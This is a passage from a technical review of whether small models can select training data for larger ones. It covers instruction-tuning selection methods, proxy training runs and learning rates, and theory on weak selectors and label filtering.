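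*InstructDiff*, from January 2026, uses a method related to CoLoR-Filter, with a base model and a copy that has had further training. The copy trains on a random 10% of the pool. The method then measures two changes between the base model and the copy for each example: the change in loss, and the change in entropy, which is the uncertainty in the model's predictions of the next token. It drops the 10% of examples at each end of the loss ranking and keeps those with the lowest value of

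entropy of the base model − entropy of the copy

In mathematics, the lowest values are negative, so training made the model less certain about how a solution would continue. The researchers interpret this as preserving several ways to reach an answer.

In the experiment described in the opening section, small models selected 1,000 problems from a pool of 10,000 for training Qwen2.5-7B. With the 0.5B model's selection, Qwen2.5-7B scored higher than with a random selection on all five mathematics tests. Its average was 28.4, compared with 27.05 after training on the full pool. The gain over random selection was a little under half of the gain when Qwen2.5-7B selected its own problems.

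That fraction is uncertain because a later table in the same paper gives 27.93, not 31.63, for Qwen2.5-7B choosing its own data. If the lower figure is correct, the 0.5B selector did at least as well as the 7B model. The two figures differ by more than the 0.5B selector gained over random choice, so small differences between selectors deserve little weight.

For this method, the selector's family seems to have mattered more than its size. The 7B Qwen learner averaged 26.31 and 25.74 when two 8B Llama models chose its data, about the same as with random data, and 30.84 when a 14B Qwen model chose it. Even a tiny Qwen model was a better selector than the 8B Llama models. The 7B and 14B Qwen models' choices overlapped by more than 60%, while those of Qwen and Llama models overlapped by 15 to 20%.

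*InstructDiff* also compares against Superfiltering, which makes it a useful independent test of that method. The learners were Qwen2.5-7B for mathematics and LLaMA3-8B for the other three subjects. They selected 10% of the examples from pools of 10,000, or 20% for code.

| Training data | Mathematics | General instructions | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 12.61 | 0.81 | 47.87 | 39.6 |
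| Full pool | 27.05 | 4.93 | 53.14 | 43.0 |
| Random choice | 25.80 | 3.81 | 46.76 | 40.8 |
| Longest responses | 18.78 | 6.98 | 38.85 | 43.0 |
| IFD | 21.99 | 6.52 | 44.59 | 37.1 |
| Superfiltering | 25.31 | 7.35 | 38.29 | 39.4 |
| InstructDiff | 31.63 | 7.47 | 56.42 | 45.1 |

On general instructions, the data Li and colleagues designed it for, Superfiltering scored nearly twice as high as random selection. It did worse than random selection in the other three subjects, and in medicine it left the learner almost 10 points below its starting score. The original form of IFD, in which the learner scores the data, also did worse than random selection there, so the small selector can't fully explain the failures. A likely cause is the assumption that a response is more valuable when the instruction does little to predict it. This favours stories and essays, but the correct answer to a medical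 question should follow closely from the question.

### Pools of millions

The experiments so far chose about 100,000 examples at most, and usually a few thousand, while developers of widely used open models train on hundreds of thousands or millions. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* tests whether methods developed on small pools work at that scale. Its main pool has 5.8 million examples from a dozen sources, with 71% coming from Open Orca.

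The researchers trained Llama 2 7B and averaged its results over seven tests, covering knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, questions in several languages, code, reading and chat. For the random baseline, they drew equally from each source where possible. The first two columns below show results with a separate set of 10,000 examples for each test, and the last shows results with a single set of 326,000.

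| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced by source | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Middle perplexity | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Similarity, small embedding model | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| Similarity, learner's own representations (RDS+) | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

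IFD and both forms of perplexity selection did worse than random choice in every column, and even worse with a larger pool. Choosing 10,000 examples keeps one in 20 from a pool of 200,000, but only about one in 580 from a pool of 5.8 million. As selection gets stricter, examples that the score overrates make up more of the chosen set.

A 7B model computed these scores, so the failures come from the criterion itself rather than from using a small selector. A small model that accurately reproduced the scores would fail too. The largest runs, with up to 2.5 million examples, compared only random selection and RDS+, so there is no evidence about IFD at that scale.

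RDS+, the most successful method, compares each candidate with 8 to 500 sample questions from the target test. It uses the learner's internal representations to convert both to vectors, then keeps the candidates most similar to the samples. Like CoLoR-Filter, it therefore uses information about the target, which IFD does not. When the researchers replaced the samples with questions from an unrelated chat test, the result with 326,000 examples was still 50.4. With a second pool and a newer learner, Llama 3.1 8B, the same substitution did worse than random choice, scoring 67.3 against 74.7.

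Small selectors look better with this method. In a separate test on 100,000 examples, the researchers used eight models to choose data for eight learners of up to 70B parameters. Data chosen by the smallest selector, a 1.5B Qwen model, gave an average score of 61.9. Llama 2 7B's choices gave the highest average, 63.0, while those of the two 70B selectors gave 62.4 and 62.5. Llama 3.1 70B scored 82.7 with the 1.5B model's choices and 82.1 with its own. The selectors were roughly interchangeable, but the comparison has no random baseline, so it doesn't show how much any of them helped.

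Selection also took enough compute to cancel the benefit at small budgets. For RDS+ with a 7B selector, the benefit justified the extra compute only when the researchers kept about 326,000 examples or more. They suggest using smaller selectors to reduce the compute needed.

### Long answers and the models that judge them

IFD's results were poor except on the chat test. On AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares responses, a model trained on 326,000 examples chosen by IFD scored 57.4, against 43.2 for random choice. On SQuAD, which asks for short answers from a passage, the same model scored 17.0, against 87.9 for random choice. The researchers found that IFD had selected a disproportionate number of ShareGPT conversations, which people had with ChatGPT. Those conversations are good training for chat but possibly not for giving answers of two or three words.

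Most of the evidence for small selectors on Alpaca comes from language models acting as judges. Li and colleagues warn that response length may affect AlpacaEval's results. Difficult examples tend to be long. In the study of learning percentage, the hardest 1% of Alpaca had responses averaging 547 characters, about twice the dataset's average of 270. A learner trained on them probably writes longer responses, and a judge may prefer these whether or not they are more useful.

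*InstructDiff* also tested keeping the examples with the longest responses, which requires no model. On general instructions, this method scored an average of 6.98, capturing about 90% of Superfiltering's advantage over random choice. The AlpacaEval part of that average includes a correction for length, so a judge's preference for long responses can't easily explain the whole gain. Training on long responses may really improve general chat, in which case a developer could get most of Superfiltering's benefit by counting characters.

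The human comparisons partly guard against this problem, but they are small. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the selected data had a sizeable lead only on Alpaca. In the study of learning percentage, ten students preferred a model trained on a selected 5% of Alpaca by 58 to 50, with 42 ties, but that 7B model had selected its own training data.

In Li and colleagues' accuracy tests, which don't involve a judge, models trained on the selected data scored higher than models trained on the full dataset. However, these tests didn't include a comparison with randomly chosen data. A model trained on 5% of the data takes a twentieth as many steps, and Alpaca's mediocre responses may do less damage in a shorter run, so a random 5% might have raised accuracy too.

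Superfiltering's advantage was not stable, even on general instructions. When *InstructDiff* enlarged the pool from 10,000 to 52,000 examples and kept 10%, Superfiltering averaged 6.61, against 7.20 for random choice and 7.34 for the full pool. In mathematics, with a pool of 100,000, Superfiltering scored 27.51, against 27.94 for random choice. Li and colleagues had found a clear gain with a pool of 52,000, but with an older learner and different test instructions. *InstructDiff* also proposes a competing method, which is a reason for some caution about how well it tuned the alternatives.

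## Whether a small model's ranking holds for a larger one

In Superfiltering, GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7B ranked Alpaca's examples fairly similarly, but their top choices mostly differed. When researchers report that a small model's judgements carry over to a larger one, they may mean that the two models rank the data alike, that they would keep the same subset, or that the large model performs as well when trained on the small model's choices as on its own. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

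### Agreement on ranks, subsets and results

Suppose a large and a small model rank ten invented examples, A to J, from best to worst.

| Example | Large model's rank | Small model's rank |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 2 |
| E to J | 5 to 10 | 5 to 10 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. For n examples, with d the difference between an example's two ranks, it is

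correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n × (n² − 1)]

Four examples differ by two places, so Σd² is 16 and the correlation is 1 − 96/990, or 0.90. Yet if a developer keeps only two examples, there is no overlap, because the large model's top two are A and B and the small model's are C and D. If the developer keeps five, both models select A to E. The correlation counts every position, including those of bad examples that are easy to agree on, while strict selection depends only on the top of the ranking.

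A small model and a large model could select different examples that train equally good learners. Suppose the small model picks examples A and B, and the large model picks C and D. If A and C both teach the addition of fractions, and B and D both teach long division, the two pairs teach the same skills. Selections that mostly overlap can also produce different results. Two selections may share 95 of their 100 examples, but if the small model's other five contain wrong answers, the learner trained on its selection may do noticeably worse. Finding out whether a small model's choices are good enough requires training learners on both selections and comparing them.

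### Whether a better model is a better selector

Fang, Jose and colleagues (2023), in *Data Filtering Networks*, tested whether a stronger model is a better judge of data than a weaker one, using images and captions from the web. Most of their selectors were CLIP models, which turn images and captions into vectors and learn to give matching pairs similar vectors. A CLIP filter measures how similar each image is to its caption and discards pairs that score below a threshold.

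"Data Filtering Networks" compared CLIP models of varying accuracy as filters for the same pool of 128 million image-text pairs, training a new model on each selection. A filter's accuracy on ImageNet did not predict the accuracy of the model trained on its selection. One filter with 30% lower ImageNet accuracy than OpenAI's CLIP models selected equally good data.

The filter's training data mattered much more. Fang and colleagues gradually replaced 10 million pairs from Conceptual 12M, a relatively clean collection, with unfiltered web pairs. The filters' own accuracy fell steadily as the share of web data rose, but even a small amount of web data made the filters select data that was only slightly better than unfiltered data. This is probably because a model trained on mismatched captions becomes worse at detecting them, even if it can still recognise what is in a picture.

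The choice of what to measure also mattered more than the strength of the filter's network. The three filters below were all trained on Conceptual 12M. The first two classify images by whether they look like the clean images, while the third compares each image with its caption.

| Filter | Learner's ImageNet accuracy (%) | Learner's average on 38 tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 25.8 |
| Classifier using a small image network | 20.3 | 25.7 |
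| Classifier using OpenAI's CLIP | 21.8 | 27.6 |
| New CLIP model | 28.9 | 33.5 |

OpenAI trained its CLIP model on 400 million pairs, but using it as the basis of an image classifier added only 1.5 points of ImageNet accuracy over the small network. In another comparison, Fang and colleagues trained a CLIP filter on about 30 million public pairs, and it selected better data than OpenAI's model of the same size. Models trained on the data it selected reached 30.7% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 28.5% for those trained on the OpenAI model's selection. With a pool ten times larger, the accuracies were 59.1% and 57.8%.

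A filter's abilities do have some effect, however. Fine-tuning a filter on ImageNet and two sets of captioned images raised the learner's ImageNet accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8%, and its average across all the tests from 55.0% to 56.0%. Much of that gain probably came from steering the selection towards ImageNet, just as CoLoR-Filter steers selection towards its own target. Changing the filter's size brought little benefit. The final filter used one of the smaller CLIP designs, and a much larger model trained on the data it selected reached 84.4% on ImageNet.

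Fang and colleagues also found that clean data was more useful for training the filter than for training the learner. They had 357 million images with captions that people had checked. When they trained a filter on these pairs and a learner only on the data it selected, the learner reached 72.9% on ImageNet. A learner trained on the clean pairs plus data selected by OpenAI's CLIP reached 70.6%. Nait Saada and colleagues similarly advise using high-quality text to train the filter rather than the learner, arguing that small high-quality sets lack the variety that pretraining needs.

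### What later work on text found

Experiments with text mostly support the finding about the filter's training data. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), researchers gave a French quality classifier a larger, unfiltered set of good examples, and the learner trained on the text it selected performed worse. They suspect that many of the extra examples had little educational value, which made good text harder to distinguish from ordinary web pages.

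They also found that drawing a new random sample of examples for the classifier changed the learner's results more than retraining the learner with a new random seed. Two classifiers of the same design and size can therefore choose data of different value. A comparison between one small selector and one large selector may partly reflect chance in which examples were drawn, and repeating only the learner's training would not reveal that effect.

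A simple selector can also do well if a better method supplies its examples. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) defines good documents as those on which models' losses best reflect the models' abilities, and uses a fastText classifier trained on such examples to score the pool. Models of several sizes did better when trained on the data it selected than on random data or data selected by other recent methods. A stronger classifier trained on the same examples might do better still.

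Other results favour strong models. Marion and colleagues' 52B model ranked web text better than their 124M model, though the larger model had also trained on more data. Kong and colleagues' 70B grader produced much better training data than their 7B grader. These findings may be compatible with those on CLIP. General ability should help a grader answer a question about educational value sensibly, while a classifier that compares a page with examples needs much less of it.

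There may be no single best selector. *QuaDMix* (2025) combines the scores of three quality filters. Using only the DCLM classifier gave the best result on MATH, but combining all three did best overall.

### When small and large learners need different data

Even if two models rank the training data identically, the data selected for one can be a bad choice for the other. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia found that small and large learners did best with data from opposite ends of the ranking.

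Dang and colleagues had two stronger models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 3 27B, answer every problem in MATH12K, a set of mathematics problems. Before any fine-tuning, the learner computed how likely it was to produce each answer. The two training sets covered the same problems, one with the most likely answer to each and the other with the least likely. They then trained five Qwen models on each set for five epochs. They tested each model four times per epoch on ten tests, mostly of mathematics, and recorded its best score on each test.

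The table counts the tests on which each training set gave the higher score.

| Learner | First epoch: high likelihood | First epoch: low likelihood | Five epochs: high likelihood | Five epochs: low likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 3B | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 4B | 10 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| 7B | 8 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| 8B | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

After one epoch, every model did better when trained on the most likely answers. With longer training, the 7B and 8B models did better with the least likely answers, but the smaller models still did better with the most likely ones. The 3B model's best average was 33.38 with the most likely answers and 24.63 with the least likely. The 1.5B model trained on unlikely answers tended to repeat the question or a wrong result instead of reasoning.

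The reversal is much clearer at 8B than at 7B. The 8B model's best average was 70.69 with the least likely answers and 66.64 with the most likely, and the least likely answers stayed ahead at every test from early in the third epoch. The 7B model's best averages were 46.19 and 45.41, and the least likely answers were ahead at only five of the 20 tests. Llama models showed a similar but weaker pattern. A 3B Llama did better with the most likely answers on nine of the ten tests. An 8B Llama did better with the least likely on six, and its best averages were 20.93 and 20.10.

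Dang and colleagues explain the pattern with a theorem about simple linear models, in which a student learns from a teacher's answers:

student after training = student before training + P × (teacher − student before training)

P keeps only the part of the difference that the data reveal and the student can represent. Suppose the teacher differs from the student by 3 units in one direction and 4 in another, and that likely answers reveal only the first difference and unlikely answers only the second. A large student can move 3 units when trained on the likely answers or 4 when trained on the unlikely ones. A small student that can change only in the first direction moves 3 units on the likely answers and not at all on the unlikely ones. The theorem describes where training ends, so it doesn't explain why likely answers also gave the large models a better start.

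Several features of the experiment make it hard to attribute the reversal to size alone. The five Qwen models come from different generations, and the 7B one had already been specialised for mathematics. The Qwen models probably assigned higher likelihood to the larger Qwen's answers than to Gemma's, so choosing by likelihood may partly have meant choosing one teacher's answers over the other's. The likelihood formula also doesn't divide by length, so if the researchers applied it as written, the least likely answers were longer on average. Moore and Lewis divided their score by length because of the same problem.

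The scores call for some caution because each is the best of up to 20 tests, which favors runs whose results fluctuate. Also, three of the hundred five-epoch scores are lower than the matching first-epoch scores, which should be impossible because the five epochs include the first. Neither problem is likely to explain the 8B model's steady lead.

Every learner in this experiment scored its own data, so the results don't show how well a small selector would have chosen for the 8B model. But they show that testing a selection rule on a small learner can be misleading. A developer who tried both sets on the 1.5B model, or on the 8B model for only one epoch, would have seen better results from the most likely answers. Ankner and colleagues took a similar risk by choosing perplexity bands with 1B learners and reusing them for 3B learners, though the choice still helped.

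### Small training runs for whole datasets

A proxy run avoids some of these problems because it tests a whole dataset on a small model. Developers often choose between selectors this way, as Gowtham and colleagues did for *FLUX*. Errors in scoring individual documents can average out over a dataset, so small and large models may rank datasets similarly even when they rank many documents differently.

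*Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) compares 57M- and 760M-parameter models trained on a range of datasets, with 175 times less compute used for the smaller models. It reports strong agreement between the two sizes. Datasets that gave the small model a low loss on a given test text generally gave the large model a low loss on it too. The strength of the correlation depended on the test text and on the size of the small model.

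In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) measured how often a developer relying on a small model would choose the wrong dataset, which a correlation doesn't show. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4M to 1B parameters, on 25 datasets, with three random seeds for each combination. The datasets included C4, Dolma and several versions of the same web text filtered by the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers at different thresholds. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, they checked whether the one that was better for a small model was also better for the 1B model, judged by average accuracy on ten tests.

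Magnusson and colleagues used 150M models to predict which of two datasets would train the better 1B model, and they were right for about 80% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Each 150M run takes roughly 2% of the compute of a 1B run. Many of the errors probably involve datasets of nearly equal value, since the 1B models' accuracy varied by up to 2 points between seeds. But some datasets overtake others as models grow, and a ranking at one size can't predict this. The researchers often saw such crossings, though they found them hard to tell from noise. Eight methods that extrapolated from several model sizes did no better for the same compute.

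Some abilities are much easier to predict than others. Small runs predicted the better dataset for ARC-Easy with a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the full run. HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, needed far more compute. For BoolQ, predictions clearly beat chance only when they came from partly trained models of the full 1B size. *QuaDMix*, which used small models to decide how to weight its filters, had the same difficulty with HellaSwag.

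A more sensitive measurement than accuracy helps with some tests. A small model may fail nearly every programming problem whatever it trains on, so its accuracy doesn't help in choosing between datasets, but the probability it assigns to the correct solution can still vary. Magnusson and colleagues used that probability to raise the share of correct decisions for two programming tests from around chance to 80%. They could also use it to predict the better dataset for MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag more than 80% of the time, with 0.01% of the full compute. It did not help with mathematics.

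### Why the learning rate can reverse the result

Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every dataset at a given model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, argue that this makes the comparison less fair than it looks, because developers usually tune the settings of a large run to its data. The best dataset is then the one that performs best after this tuning.

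The most important setting was the learning rate, which determines how much the parameters change at each training step. Wang and colleagues trained 125M-parameter models on the DCLM dataset and on a version of it with stricter removal of repetitive text. The original dataset gave better results at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher rate that was also a reasonable choice.

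They then compared 23 datasets, using small models of 70M to 125M parameters and target models of 774M and 1B. For each dataset, they tuned the target model's learning rate and two other settings. When the small models used standard learning rates, their rankings of the datasets had a correlation below 0.75 with the 774M model's. When they used rates below 0.0001, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three kinds of small model. Using a standard rate could lead a developer to choose a dataset that gave the large model a loss more than 0.25 higher than the best dataset would.

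One remedy is to train the small models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. Such a model learns too slowly to be useful as a product, but its ranking of datasets appears early. In one test, a little over a quarter of the usual training steps gave a correlation above 0.95. Random variation between runs also affects the ranking less at low learning rates.

The reason for the reversals can be seen in a single training step. If η is the learning rate, then

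change in validation loss ≈ −η × a + (η² / 2) × b

Here a is the alignment between the training and validation data, or how much a step that reduces loss on one also reduces loss on the other. The second term, b, reflects curvature. When b is large, a long step overshoots and loses some of the benefit. The figures below are invented.

| Invented dataset | a | b | Change in loss at η = 0.01 | Change in loss at η = 0.1 |
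|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.0 | 20 | −0.0090 | 0 |
| Y | 0.8 | 4 | −0.0078 | −0.0600 |

At the low rate, alignment determines the result and X is better. At the high rate, Y is better because X overshoots so much that it gains nothing. The effect of curvature scales with the square of the learning rate, so lowering the rate shrinks it much faster than the effect of alignment.

This explains why rankings change, but not why the ranking at a low rate should be the right one. If each dataset in the example used its own best rate for this one step, Y would reduce the loss by 0.08 and X by 0.025. Wang and colleagues therefore need a further argument about full training runs. They propose that alignment reflects how similar the training data is to the validation data, which limits how low the loss can eventually go, and that this similarity is mostly consistent across model sizes.

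Their measurements support the proposal. At low learning rates, the 125M and 774M models' alignment, summed over the first 2,000 steps, had a correlation above 0.98 across the 23 datasets. At higher rates, the small model's alignment also predicted the tuned large model's ranking, with a correlation of about 0.88, while the correlation for the small model's actual loss fell below 0.4. Wang and colleagues also prove that low rates preserve the ranking when a model is wide enough, but only for a simplified network in which training changes just the last layer.

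Training small models at low learning rates may predict a larger model's ranking of datasets somewhat less well than Wang and colleagues' results suggest. Their main comparisons used loss on text from the Pile, and ten of the 23 datasets were mixtures of the Pile's own sources, so similarity to the validation text probably counted for more than it would elsewhere. In one comparison, half of the dataset that did best after tuning was "tail" pages, which a Wikipedia-trained model had found hardest to predict. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Wikipedia being only a small part of the Pile. Low learning rates also improved the predictions for most of five downstream tests. But their target models, like those of Magnusson and colleagues, had at most about 1B parameters, so it is unknown whether the same small runs would rank datasets correctly for a model a hundred times larger.

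## Why a weak selector can be good enough

A small model often ranks data differently from a large one, yet models trained on the data it selects often do better than models trained on a random sample. This is partly because a selector can be wrong about many documents and still improve the training set.

### The same number of mistakes

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 documents in a pool are useful. A selector that keeps 80% of the useful documents and 20% of the rest ends up with 160 of each. Half of the selected documents are useful, compared with a fifth of the pool. A random sample of the same size would contain about 64 useful documents.

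Suppose a labeller writes answers to 1,000 questions and gets 80% of them right. The other 200 answers go into the training set as if they were correct.

The selector and the labeller each make 200 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. The selector leaves out 40 useful documents, which may not matter if the pool has plenty of others, and keeps 160 useless ones, which take up training time. It adds no errors that weren't already in the pool, but the labeller's mistakes are new errors that the learner is trained to reproduce.

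The difference between a selector's errors and a labeller's errors is less sharp in practice. A selector may wrongly keep a document that contains false statements, and the learner will then train on them. A learner may also overcome a labeller's scattered mistakes if most answers to similar questions are right. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) separates a weak labeller's errors into those that a linear learner learns and those that it filters out, so accuracy alone doesn't show how good the labels are for training.

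A selector needs little skill to improve on random choice. *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) gives the minimum as

α + β < 1

where α is the share of good items that the selector discards and β is the share of bad items that it keeps. In the example above, the sum is 0.4. If the sum were 1, the selector would keep good and bad items at the same rate, and its choices would be no better than random ones. A selector that discards 70% of the useful documents and keeps 10% of the rest still passes, with a sum of 0.8. It keeps 60 useful documents and 80 useless ones, so 43% of the selected documents are useful.

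A selector can pass this test and still produce a poor training set. If only 10 of the 1,000 documents were useful, the first selector would keep 8 of them along with 198 useless ones, raising the useful share from 1% to only about 4%.

### One bit per document

The selector contributes little information. It only decides whether to keep each document, which conveys at most one bit, and the learner gets everything else from the document.

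Inane, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Data Selection*, use such a count in a proof about classification. If a selector keeps m of n examples, and each example's label holds B bits, the selected set can convey at most

n + m × B bits

The first term is the information in the choice of examples, and the second is the information in their labels. For text, B can stand for the content of a whole document. If each document has 1,000 tokens and a good language model has a perplexity of 8 on it, the content is 3 bits per token, or 3,000 bits per document. Choosing 320 of 1,000 documents takes about 900 bits, while the chosen documents contain about 960,000 bits.

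A model that can't write a correct proof can still help another model learn from correct proofs, partly because the proofs come from the pool. The selector only has to detect some sign that they are worth keeping, whereas a labeller would have to write them.

The number of bits a selector provides is a poor measure of its influence. Ten bits are enough to pick one book from a library of 1,024, and that choice determines what the reader learns. A selector that consistently picks fiction over science can greatly change a learner's abilities while providing very little information.

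### Choosing examples and then getting the true labels

*Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision* (Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon, 2023) analyses a setting with N unlabelled examples and a selector, called a surrogate model in the paper, that can predict labels better than chance. Each example is selected with a probability π that depends on the example and on the selector's prediction for it. The experimenter then obtains the true labels of the selected examples and trains a new model on them, so the selector's own answers never enter the training set.

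Selection changes the mix of examples. A traditional remedy is to weight each selected example by 1/π, where π is its probability of selection, so an example with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times. This method is unbiased, meaning that the weighted sample gives the same loss as the full dataset on average. Kolossov and colleagues show that leaving out the weights can work much better.

A simple case is fitting a straight line through the origin when every measurement is equally noisy. One point at x = 10 determines the slope as precisely as 100 points at x = 1. Biased selection can fill the sample with distant points and count each one fully, while unbiased selection must give them low weights because it picks them so often. If the inputs are spread evenly on both sides of zero and the selector keeps a fifth of them, the best unweighted selection has about 55% of the error of the best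 unbiased selection. If instead most inputs have a size near 1 and a few are close to 10, the error of unbiased selection is more than 30 times that of biased selection as the selection rate approaches zero.

Text filters usually weight all selected documents equally, so they are biased in this sense. The theory suggests that this bias can help, as long as the best model for the selected data is also the best model for the full data. That condition would fail if the true relationship were a curve and a line were fitted only to distant points. The line would have the wrong slope, and more data of the same kind wouldn't correct it.

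#### Why less data can be better

Selected data can also beat the full dataset, even when every label is true. Suppose two instruments measure the same length, one with a noise variance of 1 and the other with 9. The plain average of the two readings has a variance of 2.5. Ignoring the noisier instrument reduces this to 1. The best weighted average has a variance of 0.9, so the noisier instrument provides some information, but equal weighting gives it too much influence.

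Ordinary training gives every example equal weight, so a filter can help by giving unhelpful examples zero weight. Kolossov and colleagues prove that filtering can help in linear and logistic regression when the model's form doesn't quite match the data. In their theory, selection can't beat training on the full dataset when the form does match and there are many more examples than parameters. Large language models never match their data exactly, so the first case is probably more relevant to them, but the proofs cover only much simpler models.

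#### The image experiment

Kolossov and colleagues tested the method on street images taken from a car, where the task was to detect whether another car was visible. The selector and the learner were both logistic regressions on 2,048 features extracted by an existing image network. The pool contained 34,345 images. The weak selector was trained on 1,472 separate images and the strong one on 14,720. Both selectors favoured images whose labels they predicted with low confidence.

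Learners trained on the selected images did better than a learner trained on the full pool, as long as the selector kept at least about 40% of the images. The choice of selector made little difference to the test error, although the strong selector had trained on ten times as many images as the weak one. With a pool of only 3,434 images, the weak selector chose better than the strong one.

One possible reason, based on the theory, is that taking a selector's predictions at face value leads to neglecting examples on which it is confident but wrong. Suppose a selector estimates that 5% of the images in group A and 45% of those in group B show a car. If both groups matter equally, the number of labels for each should be proportional to √(p × (1 − p)), where p is the true share of images with a car. Using the estimates directly gives group B about 2.3 times as many labels as group A. If both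 estimates could be five points too low, the safest plan is to treat them as 10% and 50%, which reduces the ratio to about 1.7. Kolossov and colleagues prove more generally that selection should be based on the worst case among the models that can't be ruled out. A weak selector's less confident predictions may happen to produce a selection closer to this cautious one.

This doesn't mean that weak selectors are generally better. The selector had the same form and input features as the learner, and was weak only in that it trained on fewer images. In simulations with artificial data, results got gradually worse as the selector's quality fell.

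#### Whether the selector passes on what it knows

The weak selector had trained on labelled images that the learner never saw, so it might have passed on some of what it learned from them through its choices. Kolossov and colleagues concluded that this can't be the whole explanation. At a selection rate of 50%, the learner used about 17,170 labels. Adding the 1,472 used to train the selector brings the total to 54% of the labels in the full pool, and the learner still beat one trained on all of them.

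The selector's choices give the learner some information, because they show which images it was uncertain about. But the gain can't come from having more labelled data overall. The experiment is better evidence on this point than the proof that training on selected data can beat training on the full dataset, because the proof assumes a selector with access to the true probability of every label.

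### Hard examples or easy ones

In the image experiment, favoring images that were easy for the selector worked worse than choosing at random. In simulations with fewer examples per parameter, Kolossov and colleagues often found the reverse. The best rule for using a selector's scores therefore depends on how much data the learner has.

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Beyond neural scaling laws* using perceptrons, simple classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary. One perceptron, the teacher, supplies the true labels. A second trains briefly on the data, then rates examples as harder the closer they are to the boundary it has learned. A third then trains on either the hardest or the easiest examples.

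Keeping the hard examples works better when the pool is large, and keeping the easy ones when it is small. A learner with little data first needs to know roughly where the boundary lies, which easy examples show. Hard examples then help to place it exactly. Sorscher and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained an image network on subsets of CIFAR10.

Their theory also shows that a selector's weakness limits how strict selection can usefully be. If the selector's boundary is 10° from the true one, it misclassifies about 5.6% of inputs, and with a very large pool, keeping less than 24% of the data brings no further benefit. At 20°, it misclassifies about 11% of inputs and the limit rises to 46%. A perfect selector has no such limit, and the learner's error can fall exponentially with the number of selected examples, n, rather than in proportion to 1/n, as with random data.

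A weak selector may be good enough to discard half of a pool but not to find the best 5%. In an experiment with images of house numbers, selection by a network trained for only four epochs ran into a limit of this kind, while selection by one trained for 40 epochs did not.

#### When some of the answers are wrong

*Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) extends the analysis to pools with wrong labels. In its model, a generator labels the training data and a separate selector decides which examples to keep. In one version, the selector keeps an example only if the selector's label matches the generator's and the example has the desired difficulty. The selector gives the learner only its keep-or-drop decisions, not its labels or reasons.

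With plenty of data, a nearly perfect selector should keep the hard examples if the generator's labels are also nearly perfect, and the easy ones if the labels are poor. These results don't show what a weak selector should do, but the general formula for the learner's error covers weak selectors and agreed closely with simulations.

Strict selection was often unnecessary. Simulations compared keeping hard examples with random selection at every selection rate, in four settings that combined a large or small pool with a good or poor generator. Training on the full pool was best in three of the settings. A small set of hard examples was better only when the pool was large and the generator was good.

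On ImageNet, Dohmatob and colleagues used one model both to label images and to select among its own labels. Keeping the easy examples worked better when the model had initially trained on 160,000 images, while keeping the hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. They then retrained models over several rounds on labels the models had generated. Accuracy fell when they used every label but held steady when they kept only hard examples whose labels passed the selector's check.

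Dohmatob and colleagues also apply the theory to published results on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. A 32B model fine-tuned on 1,000 problems chosen from a set of 59,000 solved 56.7% of the questions, compared with 53.3% when fine-tuned on the whole set. On the hardest questions, however, accuracy rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. They attribute the difference to the base model, which they treat as a good generator for most questions and a poor one for the hardest. The theory fits these results only loosely, because stronger models wrote the solutions in such training sets. The results also come from separate projects with different data, and accuracy on the hardest questions was lower with 114,000 examples than with 10,000.

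These rules don't directly determine which perplexity band to choose for web text. A hard example in the perceptron model has a correct label and lies close to the boundary, whereas a page with high perplexity may contain only garbled characters. The theory still helps explain why the 7B and 8B models in Dang and colleagues' experiments benefited from unlikely answers after long training, while smaller models did better with likely ones.

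### Filtering a model's wrong answers

A weak selector can also help filter out a weak labeller's errors. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) studied training data in which a model wrote the answers and an imperfect checker chose which to keep. Training on unchecked answers can make the new model worse than the one that wrote them, a problem known as model collapse.

Let p be the share of wrong answers before checking. The checker keeps a share φ of the correct answers and a share ψ of the wrong ones. Afterwards, correct answers outnumber wrong ones if (1 − p) × φ is greater than p × ψ, which is the same as

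p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

Feng and colleagues call the value on the right the breakdown point. It depends on the ratio of the two rates, so a checker can discard many correct answers and still work well if it discards a larger share of the wrong ones.

| Checker | Correct answers kept (φ) | Wrong answers kept (ψ) | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% wrong |
| Weak | 80% | 20% | 80% wrong |
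| Cautious | 30% | 5% | 86% wrong |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% wrong |

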